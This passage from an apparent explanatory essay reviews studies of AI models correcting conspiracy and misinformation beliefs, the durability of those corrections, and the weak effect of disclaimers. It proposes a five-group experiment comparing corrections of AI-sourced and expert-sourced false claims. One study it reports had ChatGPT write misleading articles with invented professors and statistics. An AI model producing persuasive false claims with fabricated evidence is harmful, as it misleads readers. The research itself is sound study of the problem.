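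It isn't clear why the conspiracy results lasted so much longer. The specific facts the model gave people may explain it, since Costello and Pennycook found them to be the main reason these conversations work. But the political conversations may have contained plenty of facts too. People may also hear arguments about political issues every week, some of which push them back towards their old view, while someone who has stopped believing in a faked moon landing may not think about it again for months.

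The effect of a false claim can fade over time, which helps, but so can the effect of a correction, which harms. If an AI persuades someone of a false claim about taxes and only 15% of the effect remains after ten months, most of the error has disappeared without anyone noticing it. But suppose a false claim raises someone's belief by 12 points and a correction lowers it by 12. If half of the first change and a quarter of the second remain after three months, the person will be three points above where they started. A single measurement just after the correction would show no net change and miss this later rise.

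### Learning to judge without the AI

A correction would be more useful if it also helped people recognise the next false claim, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Two months after their experiment on the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when a gunman had been found on Trump's property, Costello and colleagues asked participants about the new incident. Those whom the model had argued out of a theory about the first attempt were less likely to say that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new incident.

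The researchers ran a similar test after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. About a month after talking to the model, those participants were no less likely than others to believe conspiracy theories about a church shooting in Michigan. They did score slightly lower on a general measure of conspiracy beliefs, by 3.3 points out of 100, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

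*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment in which 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. A model then discussed the items with them and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy rose by 21% with its help. But their unaided accuracy on new items, tested straight after these conversations, was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

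This might mean that people had come to depend on the model, but they may also have been tired or bored by the end of each session. When they judged items alone before talking to the model, their accuracy didn't change significantly over the month, which fits tiredness better than a lasting loss of skill. They judged only a few items at a time, so the estimates are rough.

A model may do better if it gets people to question their own thinking. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), some of the 400 participants had a conversation designed to make them reflect. Their scores for intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that you might be wrong, rose and were just as high 14 days later. But a humbler person isn't necessarily better at spotting a false claim, and might even be quicker to accept a chatbot's word.

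### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these results shows whether a false belief is harder to correct when it came from an AI than from a human expert. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same false claim from each source, correct it in both cases and measure how much of the false belief remains. No published experiment seems to do all of this.

The nearest study is *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025). They used ChatGPT to write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. In the second of their two experiments, the article included invented professors and statistics. Some participants read that ChatGPT was the author, and others read that it was a person called Alex Kennedy.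 The article influenced people's reasoning under either name. Its influence was slightly greater under ChatGPT's name in both experiments, but the difference could easily have been chance.

Spearing and colleagues then tested whether warnings could reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, which tells users that it can make mistakes, had no detectable effect. A longer warning before the article, explaining why AI can be biased or invent evidence, reduced people's general trust in AI but did not clearly reduce the article's influence. Disclaimers like ChatGPT's may do little to protect readers, although a court in Georgia gave weight to such warnings when it ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case.

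A debunking after the article worked better. The published test results imply that it removed about 43% of the article's influence. The warning and the debunking together removed about three-quarters, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. The debunking was only 77 words long and didn't answer each false argument, which may be why it did less than the corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

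Spearing and colleagues debunked only the version under ChatGPT's name, so they couldn't compare it with a corrected human version. Alex Kennedy also wasn't presented as an expert. A full test would need five groups:

- people who read the false claim from an AI and get no correction
- people who read it from an AI and then get a correction
- people who read it from a named expert and get no correction
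- people who read it from the same expert and then get the same correction
- people who never read it.

For each source, the researchers could then calculate how much of the claim's influence survives:

share remaining = (corrected group − unexposed group) / (uncorrected group − unexposed group)

Suppose a test measures how much people reason as if a false claim were true. People who never read the claim score 40, those who read it without a correction score 60, and those who read it with a correction score 50. Half of the claim's influence then remains after correction. Comparing the share that remains for the AI and the expert would separate how persuasive each source is from how hard its errors are to correct.

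Such a test would have to be large. Suppose the correction removes 43% of a claim's influence when the claim came from an AI and 63% when it came from an expert. If the claim was as influential as the article in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the test would need about 1,100 people in each of the first four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than took part in all four of Costello and colleagues' experiments combined.

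If both sources used the same words, the experiment would test only the effect of the source's label. Kidd and Birhane's argument is partly about style, so a second version should let each source answer in its usual style. Some participants should get the correction immediately and others a month later, and everyone should retake the test after several months.

The claim could come from a contested subject as long as it was plainly false. For example, both sources could say that a trial of 4,000 patients had found that raised pillows prevent migraines, when no such trial had taken place. The researchers could correct that claim without deciding which neurologists are right about pillows, then see whether people still cited the invented trial as a reason to sleep with their heads raised.
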